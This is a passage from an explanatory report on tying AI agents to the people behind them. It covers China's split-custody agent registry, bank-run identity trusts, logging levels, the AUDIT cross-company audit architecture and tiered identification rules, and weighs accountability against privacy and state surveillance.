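The pseudonymity has gaps too. All of Mara's agents share the number R81, so SIC can build a profile of what she registers. Her assistant has the same public address at every service, so two airlines can match it. The ministry's service can also return plain identities to certain government agencies. He and colleagues say they chose the service's anonymous mode, which suggests that a policy decision could end the separation without anyone breaking the cryptography.

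Registration is voluntary, but pressure to register will grow if more services require it. He et al. wrote while the system was in internal testing, before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, and they report no measurements from public use. It is unclear whether the system launched on schedule.

### Banks as keepers of the name

In a talk at the same August workshop, which SpruceID published, Wayne Chang proposes "identity trusts", regulated intermediaries such as banks or independent fiduciaries that issue credentials to agents and keep a record linking each agent to a person. Mara's bank, which already knows who she is, would give her assistant a credential that any airline could check. The bank would name her only under defined conditions, much as it now produces account records in response to a lawful request.

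An identity trust could serve as the registry in the workshop's design. The main advantage is that Mara could choose among several trusts, none of which would hold everyone's records. But each trust would hold both halves of the link for its own customers, so a single order or break-in could unmask them. Chang leaves open the conditions for disclosure and whether a trust would have to tell Mara about a request.

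| Design | Who holds the link to Mara | What it takes to unmask her | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop proposal | A registry or a neutral escrow service | Legal process; possibly only a request to the registry | The registry or escrow service |
| China's system | SIC and the MPS, half each | An order to each agency | Each agency sees its own step; only the tracing authority sees both |
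| Identity trust | One bank or other intermediary | One lawful request | The intermediary |

Adding custodians doesn't necessarily make misuse easier to notice. In the Chinese system, SIC knows only that it gave up a number, and the MPS knows only that it matched a number to a name. Each may keep a log, but nobody outside the tracing authority can combine the logs into a complete account of a trace, and nobody notifies the person traced. He et al. suggest adding an oversight body that could compare the logs. A bank would be easier to compel than two agencies, but because it sees the customer's name and the request together, it would be better placed to notice that somebody was asking about journalists.

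A cryptographic alternative divides the key to Mara's record among several custodians. Suppose the key is 7. A program computes

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, keeping the remainder after dividing by 11,

and gives three custodians *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Any two of these values determine the line, and so the key. One custodian alone can't rule out any of the 11 possible keys, and real systems use far larger numbers.

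He and colleagues concede that this approach resists abuse better than theirs. The size of the advantage depends on who the custodians are. If two agencies of one government hold the only two shares, the government can compel both, just as it can under the present system. The advantage is larger when a trace needs the cooperation of a custodian the government doesn't control.

### How much to record

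Escrow connects an agent to a person, but somebody must first connect the harmful action to the agent, which requires a record made at the time. The four settings that He and colleagues describe are to record nothing, each session, each call or each message. If the broker's agent opens a session with each of twelve airlines, makes ten calls in each session and exchanges three messages per call, these settings produce 0, 12, 120 and 360 records respectively.

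| What the airlines record | Records | What a record could prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing, so Mara needs other evidence |
| Each session | 12 | The agent was connected to this airline |
| Each call | 120 | The agent asked to buy this seat at 14:31 |
| Each message | 360 | The agent accepted a non-refundable fare before buying |

Finer records make it harder for an agent to deny what it did, but they let each airline track the agent more closely. Revocation also takes effect sooner if the agent has to prove its status at every call, because a withdrawn credential then fails at the next one. If the agent proves its status only when it connects, the credential keeps working until the session ends.

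The Chinese system records each call, but only at services that require accountability. The services keep these records for later audits or legal action, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a large, scattered body of data that a court can demand. An airline could reduce it by recording purchases but not searches, so that Mara's booking would leave one record instead of 120.

Some harms, such as a break-in through a software flaw, leave no signed record at any setting, so investigators have to rely on conventional evidence.

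### An audit trail across companies

Mara's dispute would involve three companies' records, which may not fit together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and has no way to tell whose agent made the mistake.

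Their architecture, known as AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), has four kinds of record.

| Record | What it captures | In Mara's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, approvals and refusals | Mara asks for a cheap economy ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave what authority to whom | Her assistant limits the broker's agent to economy and €550 |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in permission | Mara withdraws her permission |
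| Action | What took effect, and where | The airline issues a ticket |

Every record contains a shared trace identifier and a reference to the event before it, so an auditor can put the records in order. If Mara asked for economy but her assistant's delegation record doesn't mention it, the assistant is at fault. If the delegation record specifies economy but the broker's agent requested business class, the broker is at fault. If the broker's agent requested economy, the airline has to explain why it issued a business-class ticket.

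A separate service collects and signs the records so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Attestation can show what software produced a record. A transparency log, from which nobody can remove entries, can show that the record existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since.

Such records would contain much of what the surveillance argument is about. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose several protections:

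- the log holds only a hash of a conversation, while the text stays elsewhere under access controls;
- companies encrypt trace identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or use a different identifier with each service;
- at a company's boundary, an opaque code replaces the list of earlier participants, and only the originating company's store can translate it.

The first measure eases the conflict between permanent logs and deletion. The broker could delete the text of Mara's request once the time for disputes had passed. The remaining hash would still show that some interaction took place at a certain time, but not that she went to Oslo. These protections are not yet detailed rules. The draft's own sample access token and two of its three sample records contain the same user identifier, which a privacy-conscious company should avoid.

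Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture fails if a hostile service refuses to record what it did, or if all the operators collude. Even a complete trail doesn't let an auditor determine whether the model behind an agent is pursuing the right goals.

AUDIT has had a slow start as a standard. In May, its proponents asked the IETF for a session to form a working group and expected about 100 people to attend (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. Overlap with existing work may have counted against it. Thomas Fossati had raised that concern in May in the IETF thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, and the request itself listed six groups working on related technology.

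The proponents got their session at the November IETF meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, and excluded presentations of drafts that propose solutions. Flanagan mentions the session in her account of the meeting but reports no decision, so it is unclear whether AUDIT will get a working group.

### The case against building the capability

Security researchers have long opposed systems that give governments special access to private data. The best-known statement of this position is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), in which Harold Abelson and colleagues argued against guaranteed access to encrypted communications. Of the objections in this literature, He and colleagues answer three with unusual candour.

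The first objection is that a store of access keys gives attackers one very valuable target. Split custody addresses this fairly well, because half a link is useless by itself. The second is that special access makes systems more complex and so less secure. He and colleagues think that dividing records between two institutions, without inventing new cryptography, partly addresses this. They admit that their design does not address the remaining objection, that once a government has built a means of access, its use becomes normal and hard to reverse.

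Defenders of split custody mainly argue that it makes abuse harder, since the authorities need two orders and leave two sets of records. But needing two orders also makes it harder for fraud victims to find out who cheated them. Suppose Mara pays €525 to an agent that claims to sell airline seats, and no ticket arrives. She can't look up who is behind the agent, because the design doesn't allow private individuals to do so. She has to persuade the police or a court to act, and few police forces will seek two orders over €525. If her card issuer refunds her, she may never need the name.

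The case is different if 2,000 people report the same agent. Their losses come to €1.05 million, which easily justifies obtaining two orders to find the person behind it. The second order hardly delays the investigation, and the split protects the agent's honest customers and everyone else in the databases from a careless employee or a thief. The trace may still end with the student who sold her identity for €50, but the authorities can at least cancel the credentials of every agent registered in her name.

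A dissident's agent might book train tickets to a protest in a country whose government controls both custodians. That government can issue both orders itself. The custodians' logs would record its requests, but the dissident can't see the logs and no independent body can combine them. The logs therefore deter abuse only if some official is able and willing to object.

Unmasking people in bulk may not take much work either. If each order can name only one agent and takes an hour to prepare, unmasking a million people through two custodians takes two million hours, but if the law permits orders for whole databases, it takes two orders and one matching operation. He and colleagues accept that nothing technical prevents bulk matching where the law allows it. A court-enforced limit of one agent per order would matter more to the dissident than the number of custodians.

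He and colleagues offer a test for whether to build escrow. They favour escrow with the state if companies are the greater threat to an agent's principal, because it keeps the principal's name away from companies. If the state is the greater threat, they think people should hold their own credentials. Where courts can't restrain the tracing authority, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". For China, they state the question but leave the answer to legal analysis outside the paper. This is a serious omission, because the answer would decide whether a dissident can safely use the system.

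An identity trust in another country might protect the dissident better if local services accepted its credentials. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries. That would protect some dissidents, but it would also let a fraudster register in a country that never answers foreign courts.

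### Which interactions need identification

Some proposals would give every agent a traceable identity. Under NIST's design tenets, as Biometric Update summarises them, each agent is traceable to whoever launched it. He and colleagues report that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline. This is reasonable inside a company, which has to know what is running on its own systems, but it would be a much larger demand if applied to the whole internet.

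A universal registration rule would be hard to enforce without also identifying people. An unregistered agent can pretend to be a human visitor, so a website that wanted to exclude it would have to ask human visitors to prove they are human, a difficulty Hadfield and colleagues recognise. The rule would also burden honest users most, because criminals could ignore it or hide behind straw principals.

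Tiered rules impose stricter requirements only as the possible harm increases. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would require more of agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Chang expects the need to be greatest where agents cross company boundaries, exercise significant authority, or take actions with financial or legal consequences.

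Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World's iris scans, proposed a framework for websites called Trusted Agent Delegation in November 2026. They illustrate the problem with Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords, a bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework would let a website tell the clients apart through graduated levels of identification, without requiring every user to disclose their identity. Both companies could benefit if websites adopt it, but the example shows that a check can be useful without revealing a user's name.

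Tiers have weaknesses too. If identification starts at €500, a fraudster can avoid it by making two purchases of €300. Many small actions can also together cause serious damage, as when thousands of searches overload an airline's website. The airline can limit searches without identifying anyone, but to catch split purchases, somebody has to add up the payments made under the same pseudonym.

Government services often need identification even when no payment is involved. An office that pays disability benefits must know whose benefits an agent is applying for. At a World Bank webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, assessed how well existing public systems could check such an agent, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

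| What the service has to establish | Her rating of existing systems |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

Governments are best at the check that reveals a person's identity and worst at the check that limits what an agent may do. Eichholtzer recommends that public services accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, has set up a group to work with the bank on common rules.

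How a service checks an agent's authority also determines how much the state learns. Finland's Suomi.fi lets online services check in real time whether one person may act for another. The answer is up to date, but the query could show the operator which services people use, as with live checks on driving licences. A signed credential that the agent carries avoids the query, and Eichholtzer notes that a service can check it offline. A live check reveals little more when someone claims benefits, because the office already knows the applicant. A signed credential seems better for an agent that books a doctor's appointment or joins a tenants' association.
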